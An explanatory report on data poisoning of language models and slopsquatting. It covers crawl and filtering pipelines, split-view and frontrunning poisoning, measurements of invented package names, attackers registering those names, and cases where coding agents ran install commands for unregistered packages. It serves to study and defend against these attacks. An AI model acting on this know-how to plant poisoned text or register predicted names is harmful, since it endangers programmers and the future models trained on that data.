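# Poisoning future training data by predicting what AI models will say

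## How web text becomes training data, and what an attacker can predict

Data poisoning means placing content in an AI model's training set to change what the trained model does. The training set, or training corpus, is the text, code or images the model learns from. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, most of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker may therefore be able to influence a future model by putting the right text where the developer's data collectors will pick it up, without breaking into the company.

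The hard part for an attacker is knowing which text to target and where. Most research on poisoning used to skip this problem. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a vast literature assumes the attacker can already alter the training set and studies only the damage. They asked how an attacker would get data into the training set in the first place. Much of their answer depends on prediction, which is possible because data collection follows published lists and timetables. A model's answers and its users' questions are also partly predictable, and some attacks that exploit this do harm long before anyone trains a new model.

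As a made-up example, suppose some laboratories store their measurements in a file format called Nosuch, and a hobbyist has put up a web page explaining how to open Nosuch files in the programming language Python.

### From a web page to a model

The process starts with a crawl, an automated copy of many web pages. The largest public crawl comes from the nonprofit Common Crawl, whose list of announcements shows a new one almost every month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest crawl collected 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August 2026. It included 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so a new page like the hobbyist's has a real chance of being collected. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, summarising a November 2025 investigation by The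 Atlantic, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that train on the archive.

Few leading companies publish what they do next. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose makers released their data and methods, describes each step. The Olmo team started with 104 Common Crawl archives, which ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Software extracted the readable text from each page's code. Fairly crude rules then removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, or were not in English. These rules removed about 85% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion.

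The team next removed exact duplicates, which cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents. They then looked for near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version from each cluster. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across the collection, leaving 9.7 billion documents. This process would reduce ten thousand identical copies of the Nosuch page to one. Other teams do much the same. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline in which exact deduplication alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

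The remaining documents get a quality score. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to tell samples of good text, largely answers to questions and conversations with chatbots, from samples of ordinary web text. The score measures how closely a document resembles the good samples. It doesn't measure accuracy, such as whether a Nosuch file opens the way a page describes. The team used the scores to decide how often each document should appear in the final mix. Their report illustrates this with a curve that drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times.

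The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The Olmo mix held 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learned by adjusting its internal numbers to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant, partly by training on examples of requests with suitable responses. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that instruction tuning can weaken what the base model learned from planted text.

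For some months, a page published today can hardly affect what models have learned. Olmo 3's web data stops about a year before the date of its report, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), published in April 2026, describes a model trained on Common Crawl data up to October 2025. The page can also go on affecting models for years. CuraWeb draws on crawls from 2013 to 2024, and if the hobbyist deletes the Nosuch page, the copies already crawled remain.

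### Stored copies and lists of addresses

People who train models get datasets in one of two forms, and an attacker's opportunities depend on the form. Common Crawl and Wikipedia publish stored copies, so everyone who downloads a given crawl gets the same version of the Nosuch page, even if the original has since been changed or deleted.

The alternative is a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the content. Carlini and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, which pairs five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and makers of such lists often also have copyright or privacy reasons for not distributing copies. But the content at an address can change after the list is made. Suppose the hobbyist's page is on such a list, the hobbyist stops paying for the domain, and a stranger buys it. Anyone who then uses the list downloads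 whatever the stranger has put there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They also describe frontrunning poisoning, which works on stored copies. The attacker edits a public source just before a scheduled copy, and the copy keeps the edit even if moderators soon revert it.

A content hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. It would expose the stranger's substitution if the list's makers had published one and the user checked it. It would not detect a falsehood that was on the page from the start.

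### Why wrong answers repeat

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually from among the most likely. If a user asks for a package (ready-made code that programmers install by name) that reads Nosuch files, the model may well produce something that looks like a package name, whether or not the package exists. Fluent but false output like this is usually called hallucination.

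Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive part of this from statistics alone. They compare writing true statements with a simpler task: given a half-and-half mix of valid statements and errors, sort one from the other. A model that sorts badly must also write errors, at a rate of at least

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting task ("is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous, respectively, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. For birthdays, the bound implies a high error rate. No pattern links a person to a date, so the model can't tell whether a birthday is right if the training text lacks it, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E|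 is tiny. In a related result, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training often fails to stop these errors because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so any guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

An attacker needs a wrong answer that the model will repeat. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different false dates, which nobody could have prepared for. A mistake becomes predictable when one false continuation is much more likely than the alternatives. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews a theory that this happens when a dominant association from training outweighs the faithful one. Package names look like good candidates for such mistakes. Many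 real packages include the name of the format they read, so a question about Nosuch files probably pulls a model towards a handful of names, far fewer than the 365 possible birthdays.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended questions to each model 50 times. In 79% of cases, the answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models sometimes shared whole phrases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, because between 20% and 32% of answers that express different ideas in response to the same question also score above 0.8. Their objection seems right, and it considerably weakens the evidence from similarity scores. Their own count is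 more useful here. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. That figure is higher than typical, since time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Models from different companies also make the same mistakes, so asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement among failing models on its legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models did worse there than the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right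 answer.

Multiple-choice tests inflate these numbers because they offer only a few wrong answers. Models can invent any name, yet their inventions still overlap, though less consistently. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of the programming language Rust, found that more than one model produced 55% of one class of invented names, compared with 25% of the rest.

### What an attacker can predict

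Anyone with access to a chatbot can find out what it tends to answer. For example, they can ask about Nosuch files repeatedly and note which package names recur. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) found in *Package Hallucinations* that many invented names recur when the same question is repeated.

Users' questions are harder to observe, because chats are private, but many are easy to guess. People who receive Nosuch files will ask how to open them. The best questions for an attacker are those that few reliable pages answer, because the attacker's page can then supply the answer. This lack of reliable pages is called a data void. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, exploited one with a deliberately silly page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that there was almost no search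 interest in the topic, so Germain had almost no competition. Honest businesses make the same kind of forecast. On its blog, Common Crawl tells marketers that presence in training data now matters as much as search rankings once did, and offers them a free guide to staying visible to its crawler.

An attacker can also try to predict where and when collectors will look. A published list of addresses shows where, and a regular timetable of copies makes it much easier to predict when. For a general web crawl, the attacker knows much less. Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't know which pages the crawler will visit and compensates by posting on a great many. Such an attacker has to consider inclusion probability, the chance that a planted text ends up in the final training set.

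### Three routes to harm

A wrong answer does harm most quickly when someone acts on it immediately. Suppose a model makes up a package called "Nosuch reader". An attacker notices, registers the name in a package registry (a public store from which programmers install code) and fills the package with malicious code. The next programmer who gets the same answer installs it. Spracklen and colleagues describe this sequence, which needs only a mistake that the existing model already makes and doesn't involve training data.

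Planted content can also reach users through live search, when a model looks up web pages while it answers. Germain's page worked this way. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the page's claims within 24 hours, which is too little time to crawl the web, filter the result and train a new model. Some answers had noted that the page might be a joke, but after Germain added a line denying that it was satire, the chatbots seemed for a while to take it more seriously, as a system would if it were reading the current page. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, presents the episode as a case of training data poisoning, but it is good evidence only about live search.

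Training is the slow route. The planted page has to get through the crawl and every filter, and then a later model has to learn the claim well enough to repeat it without looking it up. Of the three routes, training is the least certain for the attacker and the hardest to undo. A registry can delete a package in minutes, but Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may mean retraining it from scratch.

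### The loop, and the evidence for each link

These routes can form a loop, and each step in it needs its own kind of evidence. A model invents the Nosuch reader. Someone publishes the name, perhaps an attacker or a programmer who pastes the answer into a public project in good faith. A crawl copies the page, the text passes filtering, and the next model learns from it that the Nosuch reader exists. That model then recommends it to more people, some of whom publish it again.

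| Link | Evidence that can establish it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Repeated questions to the model with live search off | Whether anyone published or installed anything |
| Publication | Registry records, public code, the page itself | Whether a model's answer prompted it |
| Crawl | The page's text in a stored copy | Whether the text survived filtering |
| Training set | The text in the final, filtered dataset | Whether it changed the model |
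| Next model | Otherwise identical models trained with and without the text | Whether much larger commercial models react alike |

Outsiders can rarely get the last two kinds of evidence for a commercial model, because they cannot see its training set or retrain it. They can only query the finished model, and predictability makes its answers harder to interpret. If a later model recommends the Nosuch reader with live search off, it may have learned the name from a planted page, or it may have produced the name for the same statistical reasons as the first model, without training on that page. A detail that appeared only on the planted page, such as an arbitrary version number, would be much better evidence than the name alone, especially if models trained before the page went up never produce it.

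## Package names that models invent and attackers register

### From a wrong answer to an installed package

When a programmer installs a package, the registry sends whatever the name's owner has published, and that code can do almost anything on the programmer's computer. Churilov (2026) explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can claim a name by publishing a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python, or npm, the one for JavaScript. Uploads are free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package.

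An attacker can therefore exploit an invented name like the Nosuch reader without contacting the victim and with only the access to the model that any user has. The main expense is the model's answers, and Churilov puts the cost of nearly 200,000 of them at about $1,160.

Until someone registers the name, the mistake does little damage, because the install command fails. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park describes how OpenAI's Deep Research agent wrote a small web application that crashed, then recommended installing a missing package that turned out not to exist. If an attacker had registered that name, the command would have succeeded and no error would have warned the user. Checking that a package exists is therefore weak protection. Spracklen and colleagues add that an attacker can write convincing instructions for the package and set up a matching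 code repository, which may fool even a programmer who looks into it. Some coding agents also run install commands themselves, so a programmer may never check the package.

Typosquatting, a much older attack, also depends on a wrong name. The attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for somebody to type it. Likely misspellings are easy to work out from the popular name, but to find invented names worth registering, the attacker usually has to query models. Careful typing doesn't protect against invented names, because the model makes the error and the programmer copies it. Dependency confusion, a related attack, exploits names that are real but private. An attacker publishes a public package under the name of a company's internal one, and the company's own tools may fetch the wrong copy.

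Registering package names that models invent, as a form of attack, is called slopsquatting, from "typosquatting" and "slop", slang for careless AI output. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* credits the word to Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, citing the security company Socket. The word spread in 2025, but the idea is older.

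### The 2024 measurements

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the standard measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave programming questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the questions came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The language model Llama 2 wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages, to cover a wide range of tasks.

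Identifying the packages that a piece of code uses is hard because code loads modules, whose names often differ from those of the packages that contain them. The team therefore looked for explicit install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones it would recommend for the original task. They compared all these names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024 and counted any missing name as invented.

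The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those references (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct invented names. The rate of invented references averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. All three commercial models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, so the 5.2% figure describes only one company's products. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of the three, at 3.59%.

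An attacker cares less about these averages than about whether a model will repeat a particular name. Spracklen and colleagues tested this by taking 500 questions that had already produced an invented name and asking each one ten more times. The same name returned all ten times in 43% of cases and never returned in 39%. In the other 18% it returned only some of the time, so most invented names seem to be either repeated consistently or not repeated at all. The test probably overstates how often two users would get the same invented name, because it repeated each question word for word and real users phrase their questions differently.

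An invented name is often the model's most probable answer rather than an unlucky random choice. When the team restricted the models to their most likely tokens, the rate of invented names did not fall, and on average it rose slightly. This is what one would expect if the names came from strong associations learned in training. Some of these associations are easy to identify. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages. Park found that models also combined familiar fragments of names, especially when a task called for several new libraries at once. Only 133 of the invented Python names, or 0.17%, matched a package deleted from PyPI, so deleted packages explain almost none of them.

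When asked directly whether a given package was real, three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested were right more than 75% of the time. The team therefore had models check their own suggestions, which cut one DeepSeek model's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 13.0%. Further training on answers without invented names brought the rate down to 2.7%, but the model's score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Supplying information about relevant real packages with each question lowered the DeepSeek model's rate to 12.2% in the Spracklen tests. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that this method cut the average Python rate of eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%.

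### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Churilov asked five newer models the same questions and collected one answer per question from each, 199,840 in all. All the results below come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026, which corrects the earlier ones.

Churilov reports two rates. The rate per mention is the share of package references that are invented, which Spracklen and colleagues also measured. The rate per generation is the share of answers that contain at least one invented reference. Suppose a model gives 100 answers containing 80 package references, four of them invented. If two of those four are in the same answer and the other two are in separate answers, the rate is 5% per mention (4 of 80) and 3% per generation (3 of 100).

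| Model | Invented, per mention | Invented, per generation | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate of invented packages per generation but the highest on the other measure. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected both figures. The rate per generation is closer to the risk a user takes with each question, but it makes a model look safer when it often fails to give usable code.

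All five models' rates per mention fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%. Two years of progress in coding seem to have done little to reduce this error, although the comparison is rough. Churilov took names from install commands and from the lines of code that load modules, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked models for lists of packages, which may lead a model to name something. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so if the newer models trained on them, their rates on new questions could be higher. Questions that Llama 2 wrote produced roughly twice the rate of questions from Stack Overflow.

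In 2024, models invented packages more often in JavaScript answers (21.3%) than in Python answers (15.8%), but in 2026 every model did so more often in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Churilov suggests, but did not test, that Python's more varied naming habits give a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name.

The large gap of 2024 between open and commercial models has closed for at least one leading open model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose rate is within the range of the commercial models. Smaller models still do much worse. The 24.7% average in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, from August 2026, includes some very small models. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and only 76% of runs produced code in which their detector flagged no packages. Programmers who choose a small local model for privacy or cost may be accepting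 a risk close to the 2024 level.

Coding agents that can search the web invent fewer package names. Park gave models 100 web-development tasks, then ran the ten worst through coding agents, which invented about half as many names as the models had. Cursor, a coding tool, invented even fewer when Park connected it to live search and documentation, but still invented a few. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Churilov's models had no search or documentation tools, so the rates in the table may be too high for a programmer whose agent looks packages up.

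### Why the corrected rates are lower

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, about a quarter higher. They checked names against package lists released by Spracklen and colleagues, which were older than the models' answers. If a model recommended a real package published after those lists, its name was counted as invented.

The new version checks the live registries instead. Churilov queried each registry in two ways, in two rounds on 7 and 8 November 2026, and counted a name as absent only if all four results showed it missing. If a package existed but was created after the model's answer, the model had invented a name that someone later registered. The model was right if the package already existed when it answered.

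These checks explain only part of the drop. Across the five models, the paper's counts of invented mentions fall from 7,955 to 6,363, a difference of 1,592. Packages that already existed account for 299 of these. Another 305 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and the status of a few dozen remained unclear. The largest group, 906 mentions, was correct code that loads a real package under its module name, which is unrelated to old lists. For example, a package installed as "Nosuch tools" might appear in code as "Nosuch", which the earlier versions would have counted as an invention.

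Rules like this can change a result by more than the difference between two models. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the Python average would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7% if the count had included modules that come with Python. Churilov's list of module names covers only about 1,157 common cases, so some correct code probably still counts as invented. Churilov's extraction also missed several kinds of install command, which could lower the count.

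### Names that several models share

A name is more useful to an attacker if several companies' models invent it, because one malicious package can then reach all their users. Spracklen and colleagues found little overlap in 2024, when 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov found that most invented names are still specific to a few models. On average, a pair of models shared about 22% of the names that either one invented. The closest pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 344 of 1,005 names.

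All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. This is partly because a name that models produce often is more likely to turn up in all five. Whatever the reason, an attacker could cover a large share of the mistakes by registering a few dozen names.

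Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap, both untested. The first is that companies train on much the same web pages, and many tutorials call a package by an informal name or by its module name. The second is that models apply naming conventions too broadly. For instance, the JavaScript framework Ember ships some modules inside its main package, and code loads them under names that begin with "@ember/". Models treat four of these as separate packages to install. Only the Ember organisation can publish under that prefix, so attackers can't register these four names.

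Some of the other shared names can't be registered either. Socket reviewed the 18 JavaScript names on Churilov's earlier list and judged that an outsider could register 12. PyPI's security team said its naming rules didn't block 41 of the Python names. The earlier list was longer and contained errors, so nobody knows exactly how many of the current 104 names are available.

Slopsquatting and typosquatting also overlap more here than they did in 2024. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 13.4% of invented Python names were within two keystrokes of a real package, and almost half were at least six away. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are a single keystroke from a registered package. Short names in a crowded registry will often resemble another name by chance, and npm alone now holds about 4.2 million names. Still, a malicious package under one of these 54 names could be installed because of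 either a human typo or a model's invention, and no one could tell from the name alone which its author was targeting.

### A list published by accident

Researchers who collect invented names usually keep them secret, because a published list might help attackers. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day, Churilov accidentally put the list in the project's public code repository, and it was not fully removed until 7 November. This mistake made it possible to test whether publishing a list helps attackers. The paper's first version also included ten of the names, and the second version added more.

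Before checking any registry, Churilov wrote a plan for comparing the 104 exposed names with names that had stayed private. The closest match was a group of 128 names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Matching the two groups for similar length and frequency left 87 exposed names and 101 private ones. In about six months, none of the 87 exposed names and 2 of the 101 private ones were registered.

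The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +2.5. The data are compatible with no effect or a small increase, but hardly with an increase of more than 2.5 points. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect and could easily have missed a rise from 1% to 2%. If people register 1% of private names, they would have had to register about 10.5% of exposed names for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

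The list also got little exposure. An archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider copied the repository, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if someone posted such a list where many attackers would see it. Someone registered one of the 13 names printed in the paper, which were the most visible, but nobody registered any of the 91 that were only on the list. One registration is too few to support any conclusion, and the package was empty.

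People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), counting both exposed and unexposed names, within about six months. The median delay for the private names was 89 days. One of the 25 was an npm package containing malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it reserved the name, and a third was the empty package mentioned earlier. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22. So between 1 and 23 of the 2,282 names were used for malware during those months.

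Even the 1.1% may have little to do with AI, because models and developers both tend to come up with names that sound right. To tell whether AI played a role, the study would need a comparison group of equally plausible names that models don't produce, and it has none.

Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models recommend even though the registries had already removed malware published under them, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Churilov calls such names natural targets, but that seems less true of the 13 on npm, where the registry has replaced the malware with its own placeholder. When Socket reviewed the earlier list, it classed a placeholder of this kind as impossible to exploit. The removals also don't show that the original attackers got the names from a model. The attackers may have chosen them as typosquats, and models may have picked them up later from public code or reports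 about the malware.

### How widespread the attack is

Security companies have described slopsquatting as an attack already happening on a large scale. In October 2025 Koi Security reported a campaign it named PhantomRaven, with 126 malicious npm packages and more than 86,000 downloads, and said that the attacker had chosen names that AI assistants invent. Koi published no model output to support this. Its three examples are real package names with a standard prefix left off, a mistake that people in a hurry also make. Koi also says that victims installed the packages on the advice of an AI, but it gives no evidence of this, and the download count doesn't record why anyone downloaded a package.

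Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, attributed 88 more packages to the same author and also called the method slopsquatting. But they say the author chose one large group of names hoping that developers would leave out a prefix when typing. Other names matched a company's private packages, which looks like dependency confusion.

The package author then contacted Misal and Raj and denied any malicious intent, saying the packages collected data from companies' systems to show those companies that they were vulnerable, possibly for a reward. Misal and Raj softened their wording but kept their doubts, because the packages gathered more data than such a demonstration needs, nothing in them mentioned research, and the author kept changing accounts. Since specialists who have read the code and heard from its author still can't be sure of its purpose, a registry entry alone is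 little evidence of why a package was registered.

A larger campaign followed in August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported nearly 800 malicious npm packages and quoted the researcher Paul McCarty, who said they "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The headline on the French site Clubic, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026), states as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 components in the same campaign and describes names that a program seems to have assembled from a few recurring terms. It doesn't mention AI hallucinations. The Hacker News also reported a suspected link to an earlier dependency confusion campaign, which would explain the names without a language model.

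Neither campaign, then, is good evidence of slopsquatting. To show that an attacker used a name invented by a model, we would need a record of models producing the name before the package existed, and preferably evidence that a victim followed such an answer. Churilov's data include such a record for only one malicious package. The best evidence of victims following these answers is an older experiment, cited by Spracklen and colleagues, in which a researcher named Lanyado published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it, and other projects began to depend on it. The experiment shows that the attack can work, but not that criminals use it often.

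Spracklen and colleagues estimate that even if models invented only a fraction of a percent of packages, tens of millions of code completions a day would still produce tens of thousands of invented names. But one confirmed malicious package among 2,282 names in six months suggests that few attackers exploit such names, perhaps because older methods still work.

However, Churilov's method could have missed earlier attacks. It treats a package as real if it was already in the registry when the model answered, which excluded 161 candidate names. If an attacker had registered one of them in 2025 and nobody had reported it, the model's recommendation would have counted as correct. Raj and Sahu studied this problem with a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry record. Half of the names they flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These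 packages may be harmless, but checking would require inspecting the code of each one.

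## Invented names that spread into public code and later training

When a model invents a package name in a private chat, only the person who asked sees it. If that person copies the name into a public file, such as a project's installation instructions, other people and coding agents may use it. Crawlers can also collect the file, so later models may learn the name. In the cases below, researchers documented unregistered names in public files. It is an inference that later models would learn names from those files.

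### A test package in a company's instructions

The best-known case is an experiment by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, described in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024). It grew out of a study of four models' answers to tens of thousands of how-to programming questions. One recurring answer was a command to install "huggingface-cli" from PyPI, where no such package existed. The mistake is easy to make because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a tool called huggingface-cli, but programmers install it as part of a package with a different name.

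Lanyado registered the unclaimed name and uploaded an empty package. Automatic scanners download almost everything new on a registry, so Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners alone. In three months the empty package received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an account of the experiment from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. It adds that the downloads could have come from generated code, bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes. Such mistakes seem quite likely, since anyone who knows the tool's name might try it as the package name.

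Lanyado then searched GitHub, the site where many programmers publish their code, and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. One was the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose public instructions for a research project called GraphTranslator included the faulty command. According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, the command was still there when the report was published. Alibaba later corrected it.

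In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security company Aikido, Durnas writes that Alibaba had copied the invented command. But Lanyado's evidence is the file itself, which doesn't show where its author got the command. The experiment may also have helped the mistake survive. The command failed until Lanyado registered the name, and then it installed an empty package, so anyone who tested the instructions had less reason to correct them.

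### From one commit to 237 repositories

Another case has a much clearer origin. In July 2025 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, followed a database library's official documentation and got an error because the package it named had never been published. *npx Confusion* describes how Eriksen wondered how many other projects had the same problem, then searched npm and later GitHub for commands that use npx. This program runs an npm package and offers to download it first if the computer doesn't have it.

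One missing package, react-codeshift, appeared in more than 200 repositories (project folders that hold code and its history). The name looks like a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools that rewrite old code automatically. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to one update to one repository on 17 October 2025. The update added 47 "agent skills", text files of instructions that a coding agent reads before doing a certain kind of task. Eriksen says a language model wrote them and apparently nobody reviewed them. At least two contained commands to run react-codeshift.

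By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name as a harmless placeholder, it was in 237 repositories. Almost all were forks, copies of an entire project that a GitHub user can make with one click. About 100 of them still had the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, somebody had translated it into Japanese, and another copy used a different program to run the same package. The count greatly overstates how many people chose to use the command, because someone who forks a project gets all its files, including those they never open. Eriksen found no major project among the copies.

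The placeholder had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen says packages nobody wants usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from scanners and servers that copy the registry, and none after that. Eriksen therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That's plausible, but the evidence is only 12 downloads, and a person running the command by hand would have produced the same record.

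### Documentation written for AI agents

People write llms.txt files, like skill files, for agents to read. Jeremy Howard, a language model researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. A website uses the file to list its main pages with short notes, so that a model doesn't have to read the whole site.

*Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (TechRadar, 30 August 2026) reports that researchers checked 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files named either llms.txt or llms-full.txt, the longer version of the same file. On 120 of the domains, about 2%, at least one file pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered.

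The researchers registered some of these names and published packages that contacted a server once installed. A Fortune 500 company's system contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, had run install commands for these packages. The contacts are much stronger evidence of installation than a download count, because the code had to run on a machine to make them.

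The counts are weaker evidence about invented names, because TechRadar lists typing errors and renamed or abandoned packages among the possible causes, along with hallucination. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) gives the same counts and calls the weakness slopsquatting, but neither article reports how many of the names came from a model. As Eriksen's database library shows, a project can also forget to publish a package.

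There is better evidence that unreviewed model output ends up in these files, and that crawlers collect them. *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports that Common Crawl requested such files from a large random sample of websites and collected 584,107 that weren't empty. About 1.4% contained leftovers from a chatbot's answer, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". A publisher who misses that would probably also miss a wrong package name. However, the experiment doesn't establish that any of the 120 faulty files are in the crawl.

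*We Analyzed 137K Sites*, a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs, found that 97% of llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. Named AI tools made 19.5% of the requests for the rest. Among these tools, OpenAI's crawler GPTBot made the most requests, followed by the coding agent Claude Code. Search Engine Journal concludes that the files' audience is coding agents and training crawlers rather than AI search. If so, a wrong package name in one of the few files that are read could reach both an agent able to install the package now and a company collecting text for a later model.

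### Whether a later model learns the name

Lanyado and Eriksen documented the public files and the downloads, but neither tested whether the text reached a training set or changed a later model. Deduplication would probably reduce most of the react-codeshift forks to a single document, so the number of copies matters less than it might seem.

If a later model recommended react-codeshift, that would be weak evidence that it had learned the name from the skill files, because it could have invented the name independently, as the model behind those files apparently did. The full command is more distinctive because it includes the names of particular conversion scripts, but these follow the layout of real ones, so a model might also produce them independently. A newer model may also have learned the name from articles about the case that warn against using it.

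Training otherwise identical models with and without the skill files would be a cleaner test. The experiments by Graf and colleagues with planted propaganda make the effect plausible, but a package name in a few technical files is a different kind of content, and their results don't show how often a model would pick up such a name.

### When training relies on the registry

An attacker might also corrupt training by registering a package name, without publishing any text for a crawler. This possibility comes from a method meant to stop models inventing packages. In the 2024 tests, further training on answers without invented names halved a model's coding score. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective method that avoids most of this damage.

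The model first writes code for a set of programming tasks and lists the packages that the code needs. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the names on the list and less likely to produce the others. It does this by minimising a weighted sum:

L = 1.00 · L_retain + 1.25 · L_forget + 1.00 · L_reg

L_retain falls as the model gives more probability to the listed names it produced, and L_forget falls as it gives less to the unlisted ones. L_reg covers all the other tokens, such as the surrounding code, and keeps the model's behaviour on them close to the original. The team added L_reg after an early version that lacked it made the model much worse at coding.

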